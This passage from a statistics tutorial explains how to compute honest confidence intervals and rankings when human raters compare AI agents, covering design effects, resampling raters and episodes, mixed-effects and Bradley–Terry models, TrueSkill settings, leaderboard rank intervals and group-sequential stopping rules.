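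Suppose 20 raters each judge the same 20 pairs of episodes, and A wins 232 of the 400 judgements, or 58%. Treating the judgements as independent gives an interval of 53% to 63%, a clear win for A. But with the planning variances used earlier (0.01 for raters, 0.05 for episodes and 0.19 for the rest), the design effect is about 5.6, so the 400 judgements give about as much information as 72 independent ones. The Wilson interval for 58% of 72 comparisons runs from 46% to 69%, so the two agents could be equal. A team that ignored the repetition would report a difference between two equal agents about 41% of the time.

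The Wilson formula with an equivalent number of comparisons is also a reasonable fallback when only totals survive. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) had some overall rates for 670 model outputs but no longer had the individual judgements, so it computed the interval as if there were only 52 results, one for each prompt. This is cautious because it treats all outputs from one prompt as a single piece of evidence.

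Correcting for repetition can change conclusions even in very large tests. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied the design effect to nine pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. It estimated how many questions each pair would need and repeated the calculation on 1,000 resamples of the subjects. In nearly all resamples, five or six of the nine pairs needed more questions than the test contains.

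### Resampling whole raters and whole episodes

The first practical method needs no estimate of $\rho$. In the example with 20 raters and 20 pairs of episodes, the steps are:

1. Draw 20 raters at random from the 20, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Draw 20 pairs of episodes in the same way, independently of the raters.
3. Weight every judgement by the number of times its rater was drawn multiplied by the number of times its pair was drawn.
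4. Compute A's win rate from the weighted judgements.
5. Repeat this a few thousand times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results are the ends of the 95% interval.

*Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) illustrates the third step with people responding to words. If a resample includes a participant twice and a word three times, each of that participant's responses to that word counts six times. A participant who never saw the word has no responses to count, so the method also works when each rater has judged only some of the episodes. Draws need no special treatment, because the team can count each as half a win when it computes the score in the fourth step.

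Statisticians call this method the pigeonhole bootstrap, after *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007). It tends to give intervals that are slightly too wide. In the example, the true standard error is 5.9 points and the method gives about 6.5 on average. Owen and Eckles cite a proof that no resampling method can be exactly right for this kind of data. They show that the estimated variance can be up to three times too large when raters and episodes have little effect, which makes the interval up to 1.7 times too wide. Resampling single judgements can underestimate the variance by a much larger factor. In a set of 100 million film ratings from Netflix, it would understate the contribution of differences between films by a factor of about 56,000.

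If each rater has a separate set of episodes, a team can resample raters alone, because drawing a rater also draws all of that rater's episodes. If raters share episodes, resampling only raters or only episodes leaves out the uncertainty from the other. In *Video2World* (2026), a test of coding agents that turn videos into interactive worlds, three raters each judged the same 81 comparisons, and all three agreed on the direction in only 31. *Video2World* resampled the source videos but not the raters, which is probably the best choice with only three raters, and it states that its intervals apply to this group of raters.

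Resampling works badly with few raters. With three, one resample in nine consists of the same person three times, and the method underestimates the variance between raters by a third on average. Having few episodes or tasks causes the same problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) collected human ratings of clips from 22 tasks and resampled whole tasks, because clips from one task have a lot in common. One benchmark contributed only two tasks, so the paper resampled clips for that benchmark and labelled those intervals accordingly.

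### Fitting a mixed-effects model

The second method estimates each source of variation. For a comparison in which rater $r$ sees agent A on the left and agent B on the right, both on seed $e$, the model is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})}=c_r+(q_A-q_B)+(t_{rA}-t_{rB})+(h_{eA}-h_{eB})$$

As in the score equation at the start, $q$ is the agent's quality, $t$ is the rater's taste for that agent and $h$ is how well the seed suits the agent. The new term $c_r$ is the rater's preference for the left-hand video. The model treats the qualities as fixed numbers to estimate and the other terms as random effects, drawn from normal distributions whose variances the software estimates.

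To use the model, a team:

1. Makes a table with one row per decisive judgement, recording the rater, the seed, the two agents, their sides and the winner.
2. Fits the model with standard software, such as the R packages lme4 or glmmTMB.
3. Takes the estimate of $q_A-q_B$ and its standard error, and computes the interval on this scale.
4. Converts both ends to win rates with $1/(1+e^{-x})$.

For example, if the estimated log-odds of a win are 0.32 with a standard error of 0.25, the 95% interval is −0.17 to 0.81, which corresponds to a win rate of 46% to 69%.

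The conversion gives the win rate for a typical rater and seed, whose random effects are zero. The average over all raters and seeds is closer to 50%, because a strong taste for A can't raise a rater's win rate above 100%. If the typical win rate is 70% and the random effects have a combined standard deviation of 1, the average win rate is about 67%. A paper should state which one it reports.

Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, used this kind of model for six text-to-speech systems. Listeners heard two voices give the same customer-service reply and chose the one they would rather talk to, or the one that sounded more like a real person. The model had terms for the listener, the voice, the recording and each listener's view of each system. The eight voices within each system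 varied about three quarters as much as the systems did. Researchers who test one voice per system could therefore easily mistake a good voice for a good system, just as those who test one seed per agent could mistake a lucky seed for a good agent.

In a second experiment, listeners chose between a system and a human actor. In roughly 490 judgements, they preferred to talk to Cartesia, the most popular system, over the actor 49% of the time, with a 95% interval of 42% to 57%. If the judgements had been independent, the interval would have been about 45% to 53%. The published interval is about 1.7 times as wide, which implies a design effect of nearly three, even though 100 listeners answered this question.

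A mixed-effects model makes better use of uneven data than resampling does, and its variance estimates are useful for planning the next study. But it requires more assumptions, and leaving out a term can badly distort the result. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, simulated plants on two to eight mountains, where the effect of temperature on height differed between mountains but averaged zero. A model that ignored these differences wrongly found an average effect 20% to 80% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The equivalent mistake in a study of agents is to ignore individual raters' preferences for particular agents.

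### Studies with three to five raters

Neither method can reliably measure how much raters differ when there are only three to five raters. Oberpriller and colleagues found that with fewer than five groups, the estimated variance between groups was often exactly zero even though the groups differed. The model then treated the groups as identical, and its false positive rate was about 10%. Software usually reports this as a "singular fit". Oberpriller and colleagues recommend starting with at least eight groups and switching to a separate fixed term for each group if the fit is singular. In a study of agents, using a fixed term for each rater gives a result that mainly describes those raters.

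Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, is less concerned about having few groups. In simulations with three, five or ten groups, the number of groups had little influence on the estimates of interest. But the simulated groups differed only in their baseline, not in the effects under study. They resemble raters who differ only in severity, a difference that a side-by-side comparison mostly removes anyway. The result gives little reassurance about raters who prefer different agents, because they differ in the quantity the team wants to estimate.

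With few raters, it is often safer to compute A's win rate separately for each rater and treat these win rates as the data. The multiplier of 1.96 is then too small, because a standard deviation estimated from a few win rates is imprecise. The right multiplier comes from the $t$ distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of raters minus one. In the next table, the average win rate is 60%, the standard deviation across raters is ten points, and each rater has judged different episodes.

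| Raters | Interval with 1.96 | How often such an interval contains the true value | Correct multiplier | Correct interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% to 71% | 81% | 4.30 | 35% to 85% |
| 5 | 51% to 69% | 88% | 2.78 | 48% to 72% |
| 10 | 54% to 66% | 92% | 2.26 | 53% to 67% |
| 20 | 56% to 64% | 94% | 2.09 | 55% to 65% |

With five raters, wrongly using the normal multiplier turns an uncertain result into a win for A. In *Refined Cluster Robust Inference* (2026), the normal threshold also gave too many false positives in all three simulated designs with grouped data. Bowyer and colleagues found similar results for small sets of grouped questions, where only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave accurate intervals at every size.

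Small groups of raters are common. Card and colleagues surveyed 117 comparisons from a 2019 language-processing conference and found that 57% used three ratings per item, and that three was the most common number of raters. They then simulated a study with three raters and 100 items, using variances estimated with mixed-effects models. With variances typical of most of their datasets, the study had too little power to detect differences between systems smaller than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

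A team that can't hire more than three raters can still publish each rater's win rate and state that the confidence interval applies only to these raters. If all three independently prefer A by a wide margin, the win rates will show it without further calculation.

### How much it matters to keep track of raters

The simulations by Homan and colleagues described earlier treated every rating as if it came from a different person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested what changes when the simulation keeps track of raters. They used three ways of resampling real ratings:

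- **Items and raters:** draw items and raters separately, and use the same drawn raters for every item.
- **Raters within each item:** draw items, then draw raters afresh for each one from the people who rated it. This loses track of who gave which answers.
- **Batches:** draw whole batches of items, then items and raters within each batch.

In the first dataset, DICES, 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. In the second, 17,280 people rated 107,620 social media comments for toxicity, with the same raters for all 20 comments in a batch. In the third, D3code, 4,309 people in 21 countries rated 4,554 items for offensiveness. Only the second scheme suited D3code. As in the earlier work, Pandita and colleagues simulated a model A that matched the human ratings and a model B with errors in 30% of its answers. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings that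 gave a p-value below 0.05.

On the safety data, with 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value was 0.019 when the simulation drew raters afresh for each item and 0.045 when it kept track of them. Both are below 0.05, but ignoring who the raters are makes the evidence look stronger than it is. With errors in 20% of model B's answers, 25,000 ratings were enough for a significant result when the simulation drew raters afresh, but even 50,000 were not enough when it kept track of them.

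On the toxicity data, the number of ratings needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500 when the simulation accounted for the batches. For several other measures, it rose from 500 to 1,000. These increases are approximate, because Pandita and colleagues tried only a few totals, such as 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500. For accuracy, the true requirements could be just above 250 without batches and just above 1,000 with them, or the gap could be larger than fivefold.

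The toxicity data also have only about five ratings per comment, so simulations with more raters per comment had to reuse the same people's answers. When Pandita and colleagues cut the safety data to five raters, the pattern of p-values resembled that of the toxicity data, which suggests that having few raters affected some of the results.

These are ratings of safety and toxicity, not judgements of agents' episodes. Raters may disagree more consistently about what is offensive than about which Minecraft house is better, and side-by-side choices remove some differences between raters that separate ratings retain. The effect should have the same direction for agents, because its direction follows from the variance formula, but its size has to be estimated from data on agents. Collecting those data requires storing an anonymous rater identifier with every judgement.

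### What to report

For a comparison of two agents, the most useful number is the difference between them, with its own interval. A complete statement might read: "A won 58% of 400 decisive judgements (95% interval 45% to 71%, from 2,000 resamples of 20 raters and 20 seeds)." Readers can then see that the interval covers variation across both raters and seeds. If the team had resampled only the seeds, readers would know that other raters might give a different result.

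Charts need the same care because error bars can show at least three things. Suppose 25 raters have win rates with a standard deviation of 10 points. Bars of one standard deviation extend 10 points either side of the average and show how much raters differ. Bars of one standard error extend 2 points and show how precisely the study measured the average. Bars for the 95% confidence interval extend about 4 points. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* warns that readers often mistake standard errors for the spread of the data. Bars of one standard error give a 68% confidence interval in a large sample, but only a 58% interval with three observations.

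In the BASALT 2022 results, Milani and colleagues drew error bars one TrueSkill standard deviation either side of each rating. This standard deviation measures uncertainty about the rating, so it is closer to a standard error than to the spread of an agent's performances. A 95% interval would be about twice as wide, and even that would be too narrow if raters' tastes matter, because TrueSkill treats 300 answers from one person like 300 answers from different people.

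Overlap between two agents' error bars is not a reliable test of whether the agents differ. If two averages are independent and have equal standard errors, they differ significantly at the 5% level when they are about 2.8 standard errors apart. *Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs* rounds this to three. Two 95% intervals overlap until the averages are 3.9 standard errors apart, so they can overlap even when the difference is significant. Bars that extend one standard error either side of the average stop overlapping at two standard errors, where the difference is not yet significant (p is about 0.16).

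Overlap is even less informative when the same raters judge both agents on the same seeds. Suppose A scores 60 and B scores 55, each with a standard error of 3. Their 95% intervals, 54 to 66 and 49 to 61, overlap considerably whether or not the errors in the two scores are correlated. If the errors are independent, the interval for the difference runs from −3 to 13. If they have a correlation of 0.8, because lenient raters and easy seeds raise both scores, it runs from about 1 to 9, and A is clearly ahead.

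*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) argued that an automatic judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, because the confidence intervals for the two kinds of agreement overlapped on seven of eight questions. On how well an agent handles accents, for example, the interval was −0.01 to 0.29 for the correlation between people and −0.12 to 0.17 for the correlation between the judge and people. Intervals this wide are consistent with equal agreement, but also with a considerable gap. The paper had already resampled whole sessions to get both intervals. Subtracting one correlation from the other in each resample would have given an interval for the gap, which an equivalence test needs.

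## Ranking several agents and stating how certain the order is

The 17 agents in BASALT 2022 form 136 pairs. If a team tested every pair separately at the usual 5% false positive rate, 17 equally good agents would still produce about seven false differences on average. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the false positive rate by the number of tests, so that the chance of even one false difference stays below 5%. Here each test has to use a rate of 0.05/136, or 0.037%, which raises the multiplier in the sample-size formula from 1.96 to 3.56. Detecting a 60% win rate with 80% power then takes

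$$n=\left(\frac{3.56\times0.5+0.84\times0.49}{0.1}\right)^2\approx480$$

decisive comparisons per pair, or some 65,000 in all. At the 2022 BASALT price, that would cost over $300,000 before allowing for draws.

A team needs fewer comparisons if it tests fewer pairs of agents. To find only which of 16 agents differ from one baseline, it needs 16 tests with about 360 comparisons each, or about 5,700 in all. To rank all the agents, it needs a rating model, which combines the evidence from different pairs.

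### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model gives each agent a positive ability $a$ and assumes that

$$P(\text{A beats B})=\frac{a_A}{a_A+a_B}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}},\qquad \theta=\log a$$

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 comparisons and B beats C in 60 of 100. Setting C's ability to 1 makes B's 1.5 and A's 2.25. The model then predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time, although no rater has compared them.

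Suppose the team also compares A and C, and A wins only 60 of 100. No set of abilities fits all three results exactly. Maximum likelihood finds the abilities at which each agent's expected number of wins equals its actual number (120 for A, 100 for B and 80 for C). These abilities are about 1.72, 1.31 and 1, which give win rates of 57% for A over B, 57% for B over C and 63% for A over C. Each rate is about three points from the observed 60%, well within sampling error.

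#### How much the pairs share

The comparisons with B also help to separate A from C. If the team compares each pair 100 times, the indirect estimate, through B, has twice the variance of the direct one because it adds the errors of two estimates. Combining the direct and indirect estimates therefore gives the same precision for A and C as 150 direct comparisons would.

With 17 closely matched agents, there are 15 such indirect routes between any two. If every pair has $n$ comparisons, the evidence about one pair is equivalent to $n(1+15/2)=8.5n$ direct comparisons. The number of comparisons needed per pair therefore falls from 480 to about 57, and the total falls from 65,000 to about 7,700. BASALT 2022 had three or four decisive answers per pair on each task. If these were spread evenly across pairs, each pair would have the equivalent of about 30 direct comparisons, enough to detect a 75%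 win rate between two agents without correcting for multiple tests.

#### What the model assumes

The saving depends on all agents lying on one scale. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. Every agent then has the same number of wins, so the model gives all three the same ability and predicts 50% for every pair. More data would narrow the confidence intervals around these predictions without correcting them. A team can check for cycles by comparing each pair's observed win rate with the predicted one, although with three or four answers per pair only a very strong cycle would show.

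Cycles can arise when agents are good at different tasks, because the result then depends on which tasks a pair happened to attempt. Atreya and colleagues point out that the Bradley–Terry model treats such effects as noise. They also note that a task that is very easy or very hard for both robots says little about which is better. Their alternative sorts comparisons into hidden groups of tasks:

$$P(\text{A preferred})=\sum_t \nu_t\,\sigma(\theta_A+\psi_{At}-\tau_t)\,\bigl(1-\sigma(\theta_B+\psi_{Bt}-\tau_t)\bigr)$$

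Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\nu_t$ is the share of comparisons in group $t$, $\tau_t$ is the group's difficulty, and $\psi_{At}$ is A's strength or weakness in that group. Each term multiplies the probability that A succeeds by the probability that B fails. The software estimates these numbers from the preferences alone, but the analyst has to choose the number of groups. With seven control programs, each group adds nine parameters, so a few hundred comparisons are probably enough to estimate only a few groups.

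BASALT avoids part of the problem by fitting a separate rating for each task. The mixed-effects model described earlier avoids more of it by adding terms for raters and seeds to a Bradley–Terry model.

### TrueSkill

TrueSkill, a system from Microsoft for rating players of online games, stores a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every agent. Common software starts each agent at a mean of 25 with a standard deviation of 8.33. The model assumes that an agent's performance in a single comparison varies around its skill with a further standard deviation $\beta$, which is 4.17 by default, and that the better performance wins. If A beats B and draws are impossible, the update for A is

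$$\mu_A\leftarrow\mu_A+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{c}\,v,\qquad \sigma_A^2\leftarrow\sigma_A^2\left(1-\frac{\sigma_A^2}{c^2}\,v\,(v+t)\right)$$

$$c^2=2\beta^2+\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2,\qquad t=\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{c},\qquad v=\frac{\phi(t)}{\Phi(t)}$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. B's mean falls by $\sigma_B^2v/c$. The factor $v$ is large when the result is a surprise.

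After one comparison of two new agents, TrueSkill gives the winner a mean of 29.2 and the loser 20.8, and both standard deviations fall to 7.2. If the agents already had a standard deviation of 1, each mean would move by only 0.13. Milani and colleagues chose TrueSkill over Elo, the chess rating system, partly because new agents' ratings converge quickly while those of established agents stay stable.

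#### The order of the answers

TrueSkill usually processes answers one at a time, and their order affects the ratings. Suppose two new agents are compared twice, and A wins the first comparison and B the second. B ends on 26.5 and A on 23.5 because B's win was less expected. The effect shrinks as answers accumulate, but it can still determine which of two close agents ranks higher. A team can average the ratings over many random orders, or fit all the answers together, as Bradley–Terry software normally does.

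*Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains that an Elo-style score updated after every answer can follow a changing population but never converges, while a score fitted to all the data approaches the true value if there is one. Agents in a competition don't change, so fitting all the data together suits them better.

#### The settings

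By default, TrueSkill adds a little variance to its skill estimates before every comparison because human players improve with practice. This setting should be zero for an agent that does not change. Otherwise the standard deviation eventually stops falling, at roughly 0.7 with the 80% draw rate of BASALT 2021. Shah and colleagues report a typical standard deviation of about 0.7 for that year, so if the organisers kept the default settings, collecting more comparisons would barely have reduced it.

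Another setting is the expected share of draws, which is 10% by default. A draw moves two agents' ratings closer together, and the change is larger when the expected share is lower. For two established agents rated two points apart, the change is about 1.7 times as large with a setting of 10% as with 80%. The share of draws in a pilot is a better choice than the default.

#### What the standard deviation leaves out

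TrueSkill's standard deviation doesn't account for repeated raters and videos. BASALT 2022 had about nine judgements per video. With the variance ratio of four assumed earlier, the design effect is $1+8\times0.2=2.6$, so the true standard deviation is about $\sqrt{2.6}\approx1.6$ times the reported one, before allowing for raters' tastes. TrueSkill also stores no correlations between agents, so it can't give an exact interval for the difference between two ratings.

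Resampling whole raters and whole seeds, and refitting the model each time, addresses these problems. The spread of the refitted scores then replaces TrueSkill's own standard deviation as the measure of uncertainty. The same method works for Bradley–Terry models, but an agent that wins every comparison in a resample gets an infinite score unless the model includes a prior.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

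Suppose a team has 17 closely matched agents and 1,600 decisive comparisons. A **uniform design** gives each pair about 12. Including indirect evidence from comparisons with the other agents, the evidence about any two agents is worth 100 direct comparisons.

With a **common baseline**, the team compares each of the other 16 agents with one reference agent 100 times. This gives 100 direct comparisons between each agent and the baseline, but an estimate of the difference between two other agents is only as precise as one from 50 direct comparisons. A baseline is convenient when new agents are added often, because each needs only its own 100 comparisons. The team can also interpret the results against the baseline without a rating model.

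The main risk in comparing agents through a shared baseline is that the baseline is too weak. Suppose A would beat B 60% of the time, and B beats the baseline 95% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A would beat the baseline 96.6% of the time. Distinguishing 96.6% from 95% takes about 2,400 comparisons per agent, while comparing A and B directly takes 194 comparisons.

An **adaptive design**, such as BASALT's, uses the results so far to choose the next pair. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) planned to choose the matches expected to give the most information. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information from one comparison is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the win rate. This product is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.01 when one agent wins 99% of the time. In the 2022 pool, 44 of the 136 pairs matched a human expert with an automated agent, or the random agent with another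 automated agent. A uniform design would have used about a third of its comparisons on these mostly predictable matches.

*Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (2024), a paper about the 2022 runner-up's agent, describes the pairs as randomly selected. The organisers' account of adaptive selection better fits the 394 answers about the six prominent agents, because random selection would have produced about 336 (standard deviation 17).

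Adaptive selection can leave a good agent ranked too low if the agent loses its first few comparisons by chance and the algorithm then rarely selects it again. Raw win rates also become misleading, because some agents face much stronger opponents than others. The algorithm also relies on the rating model's uncertainty estimates, so it may treat a pair as settled when most of the answers came from one rater. Starting with several comparisons of every pair and choosing some later pairs at random reduces these risks.

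Large leaderboards must also choose how often to sample each model. Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, once sampled a model more often if its score or uncertainty was high, according to the *Leaderboard Policy* it published under its former name, LMArena. Its current policy, described in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, is typically to sample every public model with the same probability. Arena also reweights the comparisons when it fits the scores. If the Bradley–Terry assumptions hold only roughly, this keeps a model's score from depending on which opponents it happened to meet. Reweighting would be unnecessary if the assumptions held exactly, because the mix of opponents would not bias the scores.

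The University of Michigan's *Why AI leaderboards are inaccurate and how to fix them* (2025) describes a test of several rating systems on withheld comparisons. Bradley–Terry was accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons. When the numbers were uneven, the most consistent results came from Glicko, which, like TrueSkill, tracks the uncertainty in each player's rating. A plausible reason is that an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit rates a new model highly after a short winning streak without adjusting for how few comparisons it has had.

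### Reporting the order

A ranked list doesn't show which positions are uncertain. The next table shows the top seven models on LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2026) as of 9 January. The leaderboard is based on people's comparisons of websites built by AI models.

| Place | Developer | Score | 95% interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | 1511 | 1501–1521 | 1–1 |
| 2 | OpenAI | 1481 | 1464–1498 | 2–5 |
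| 3 | Anthropic | 1479 | 1469–1489 | 2–4 |
| 4 | Google | 1468 | 1460–1476 | 2–5 |
| 5 | Google | 1455 | 1445–1465 | 3–6 |
| 6 | Z.ai | 1444 | 1433–1455 | 5–7 |
| 7 | MiniMax | 1432 | 1423–1441 | 6–7 |

The last column gives an interval for each model's rank. Arena computes a model's best possible rank as one plus the number of models whose entire score interval lies above its own. The worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper end is above its lower end. The OpenAI model's score interval runs from 1464 to 1498. Only the leader's interval lies entirely above 1498, so the OpenAI model's best rank is 2. Four other models have upper ends above 1464, so its worst rank is 5.

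The scores use the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead corresponds to ten-to-one odds of winning. The leader's 30-point lead over second place therefore corresponds to a win rate of only 54%. The large number of votes makes its first place nearly certain, but a user who compared the two models a few times might well prefer the second.

#### The probability of being best

A team can draw a score for each model from a normal distribution with the published mean and standard error, rank the models, and repeat this thousands of times. If the errors are independent, the leader comes first in 99.9% of draws. Second place is much less certain, going to the OpenAI model in 58% of draws, the second Anthropic model in 41% and the fourth-placed Google model in 1%. Three days and about 4,500 votes later, the second Anthropic model had moved ahead of the OpenAI model on LMArena's leaderboard, 1480 to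 1476.

For a study like BASALT, it is better to rank the agents in each resample of raters and seeds. The share of resamples in which an agent comes first roughly estimates the probability that it is best, and the middle 95% of its ranks gives a rank interval.

#### Groups that cannot be separated

The seven models form 21 pairs, so a Bonferroni-corrected test requires a gap of 3.04 standard errors to separate two models. The test can't separate the models within five groups: places 1 and 2; 2, 3 and 4; 2, 4 and 5; 5 and 6; and 6 and 7. These groups overlap, so dividing the list into distinct tiers would hide some of the results. For example, the test can't separate the third model from the fourth, or the fourth from the fifth, but it places the third clearly ahead of the fifth.

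The gap between the first two models is 2.98 standard errors, which falls just short of the corrected test's threshold, even though the leader is almost certainly the best. The correction limits the chance of making even one false claim across all 21 pairs, which is a stricter standard than asking whether one model is ahead. The probability of being best is the right measure for picking a winner, but publishing claims about every pair requires the correction.

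#### Ranking by a cautious score

LLM Stats, a site that ranks AI models, publishes $\mu-3\sigma$ as a model's score so that a short winning streak can't put a model on top. This order mixes quality with the amount of evidence. For example, if A has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 2, and B has a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 1, A scores 24 and B scores 25. B ranks higher, although the probability that A is better is about 81%. Showing the mean and its interval separately avoids this.

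### Averaging over tasks

BASALT has to combine each agent's four task ratings into one. The 2021 proposal was to rescale each task's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then average them. This keeps a task with widely spread scores from dominating the result. But if all agents perform about equally on a task, their scores differ mostly by noise, and dividing by a small standard deviation enlarges that noise.

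Shah and colleagues therefore changed the formula to

$$\frac{x-\mu}{\max(\sigma,1)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are now the mean and standard deviation of the agents' scores on that task. The house task shows why this was necessary. The published scores run from −0.12 to 0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.09, while TrueSkill's uncertainty about a single agent was around 0.7. Under the original rule, every difference on this task would have been 11 times as large.

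The change decided the competition. The next table recomputes the averages from the published scores, using each task's own standard deviation.

| Team | Published average | Average under the original rule |
|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| obsidian | 0.61 | 1.28 |
| NotYourRL | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| mina | 0.05 | 0.65 |

KAIROS, the winner, would have come fourth. Enlarging the house scores alone would have dropped it to third, and the cave and animal-pen tasks also had standard deviations below 1.

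The minimum of 1 prevents the worst distortion, but it is arbitrary. On TrueSkill's default scale, a one-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 57%. Since this is true on every task, a team could skip the rescaling and average the ratings directly. It could also convert each rating to an expected win rate against the other agents and average those, which limits how much one very strong result can raise the average.

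Whichever method a team chooses, it should also compute an interval for the average. If the errors on the four tasks are independent and each score has a standard deviation of 0.7, the average has a standard deviation of 0.35, nearly three times the gap between first and third place in 2021. If the same raters judge several tasks, the errors are not independent, so the team should draw one set of raters in each resample and use it for all the tasks.

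### Uncertainty on leaderboards in 2026

The WebDev leaderboard, which covers coding agents that use tools over several steps, had 391,241 votes on 90 models by June, according to Arena (2026). Arena's software, Arena-Rank, fits the Bradley–Terry model and computes 95% intervals from a formula, a method LMArena adopted in place of the slower bootstrap.

The software can also correct for known biases. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that these votes favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to the statistical model behind four leaderboards.

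Agent Arena, which the same company launched in June 2026, assigns a random model to each working session instead of using side-by-side votes. It records five signals per session, such as whether the user marked the task as a success and whether the agent accepted corrections. A model's score on a signal is its average outcome minus the average for a fixed mix of models. Arena reports a 95% interval with every estimate and averages the signals for the overall ranking. In its description of the method, Arena treats sessions as the units of evidence and doesn't mention grouping them by user, so the intervals may be too narrow if some people run many sessions.

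A ranking that averages several signals can differ from the ranking on one of them. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) for 22 November, based on about 1.06 million sessions, Claude Fable 5.2 leads 69 models by 107 points but is second to Claude Sonnet 5.5 on task completion. Intervals don't account for changes in what a signal measures. In October, Arena redefined its signal for command-line errors, partly because the old version gave no credit to agents that made no errors, and many models changed position.

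Robot leaderboards have far fewer comparisons. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that RoboArena now marks control programs with few evaluations, and that one of these, Spirit, was competing for first place. RoboArena also found that some volunteer teams often left their assigned evaluations unfinished. If evaluators are more likely to stop when a program they favour is losing, the missing comparisons bias the ranking, and intervals computed from the completed comparisons don't account for that bias.

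## Deciding when to stop collecting judgements

In their 2021 proposal, BASALT's organisers, Shah and colleagues, planned to run matches until the TrueSkill scores gave a "reasonably stable ranking". This took thousands of comparisons, according to the retrospective by Shah and colleagues, and a stable ranking can still be wrong.

Any average moves less with each new judgement as data accumulate. Suppose A and B have each won 200 of 400 comparisons. Ten straight wins for A would raise its win rate only from 50% to 51.2%, although the standard error is still 2.5 percentage points.

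The scores also settle on a value for the recorded episodes, which may differ from the value for all episodes. Suppose two equally good agents have played ten seeds, with the variance of 0.05 between pairs of episodes used in earlier examples. Even with unlimited judgements of those ten pairs, the win rate would have a standard deviation of about seven points around 50%, and about half the time it would settle more than five points from 50%. Different ways of sampling pairs can also give different rankings even with unlimited data, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out.

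A safer rule is to stop when the confidence intervals are narrow enough. For closely matched agents, the width depends mostly on the amount of data and hardly at all on which agent is ahead, so checking it repeatedly does little harm. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on a leaderboard of 206 vision-language models. Stopping when the interval reached 2.5 points either side of the estimate saved 80% of the evaluation cost. In a human evaluation, the interval has to account for variation between raters and episodes, or this rule has the same flaw as BASALT's.

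### Why repeated looks raise the false positive rate

If a team checks the results five times at equal intervals and stops as soon as the 95% interval excludes 50%, it will declare a winner about 14% of the time when the agents are equal. This is below 25%, five times the 5% rate for a single check, because each check reuses the earlier judgements. *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives 37% for 100 checks and 53% for 1,000.

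Even one extra look at the data raises the false positive rate. If a team finishes its planned 194 comparisons, finds no significant difference, and collects another 194 to be sure, its false positive rate is 8.3%.

Checking results repeatedly as data arrive also inflates the error rate for rankings. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) simulated six equally accurate models and computed intervals for their ranks 200 times as the data arrived. The intervals had a nominal error rate of 5%, but 30% to 51% of runs contained at least one false statement, depending on the method.

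The simplest solution is to fix the sample size and test once. The team can still monitor the draw rate, the pace of work and careless raters, provided it doesn't act on which agent is winning. It can also collect judgements until it has exactly 194 decisive ones, because the number of draws doesn't favour either agent.

### Group-sequential limits

A group-sequential plan schedules a few looks at the data and uses a stricter threshold at each. Pocock's rule, published in 1977, uses the same threshold at every look. For five looks and an overall false positive rate of 5%, that threshold is 2.41 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for a single look.

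To plan such a study for a 60% win rate and 80% power, a team would:

1. Start with the fixed sample size of 194 decisive comparisons.
2. Multiply it by 1.23 to make up for the stricter threshold, which gives 240 after rounding up to five equal batches of 48.
3. Compute $Z=(W-L)/\sqrt{W+L}$ from A's wins and losses after each batch.
4. Stop if $Z$ is above 2.41 or below −2.41, and otherwise continue to the next batch.

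At the first look, A needs a lead of at least $2.41\times\sqrt{48}=16.7$. The lead after 48 comparisons is always even, so A needs a lead of at least 18, which means 33 wins to 15.

O'Brien and Fleming proposed a rule that is very strict at early looks and close to an ordinary test at the last one. With five looks, the thresholds are 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04, which amounts to requiring a lead of 30 wins at every look. The maximum rises only to 200 comparisons.

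| Look | Pocock: comparisons | Wins needed | O'Brien–Fleming: comparisons | Wins needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 33 | 40 | 35 |
| 2 | 96 | 60 | 80 | 55 |
| 3 | 144 | 87 | 120 | 75 |
| 4 | 192 | 113 | 160 | 95 |
| 5 | 240 | 139 | 200 | 115 |
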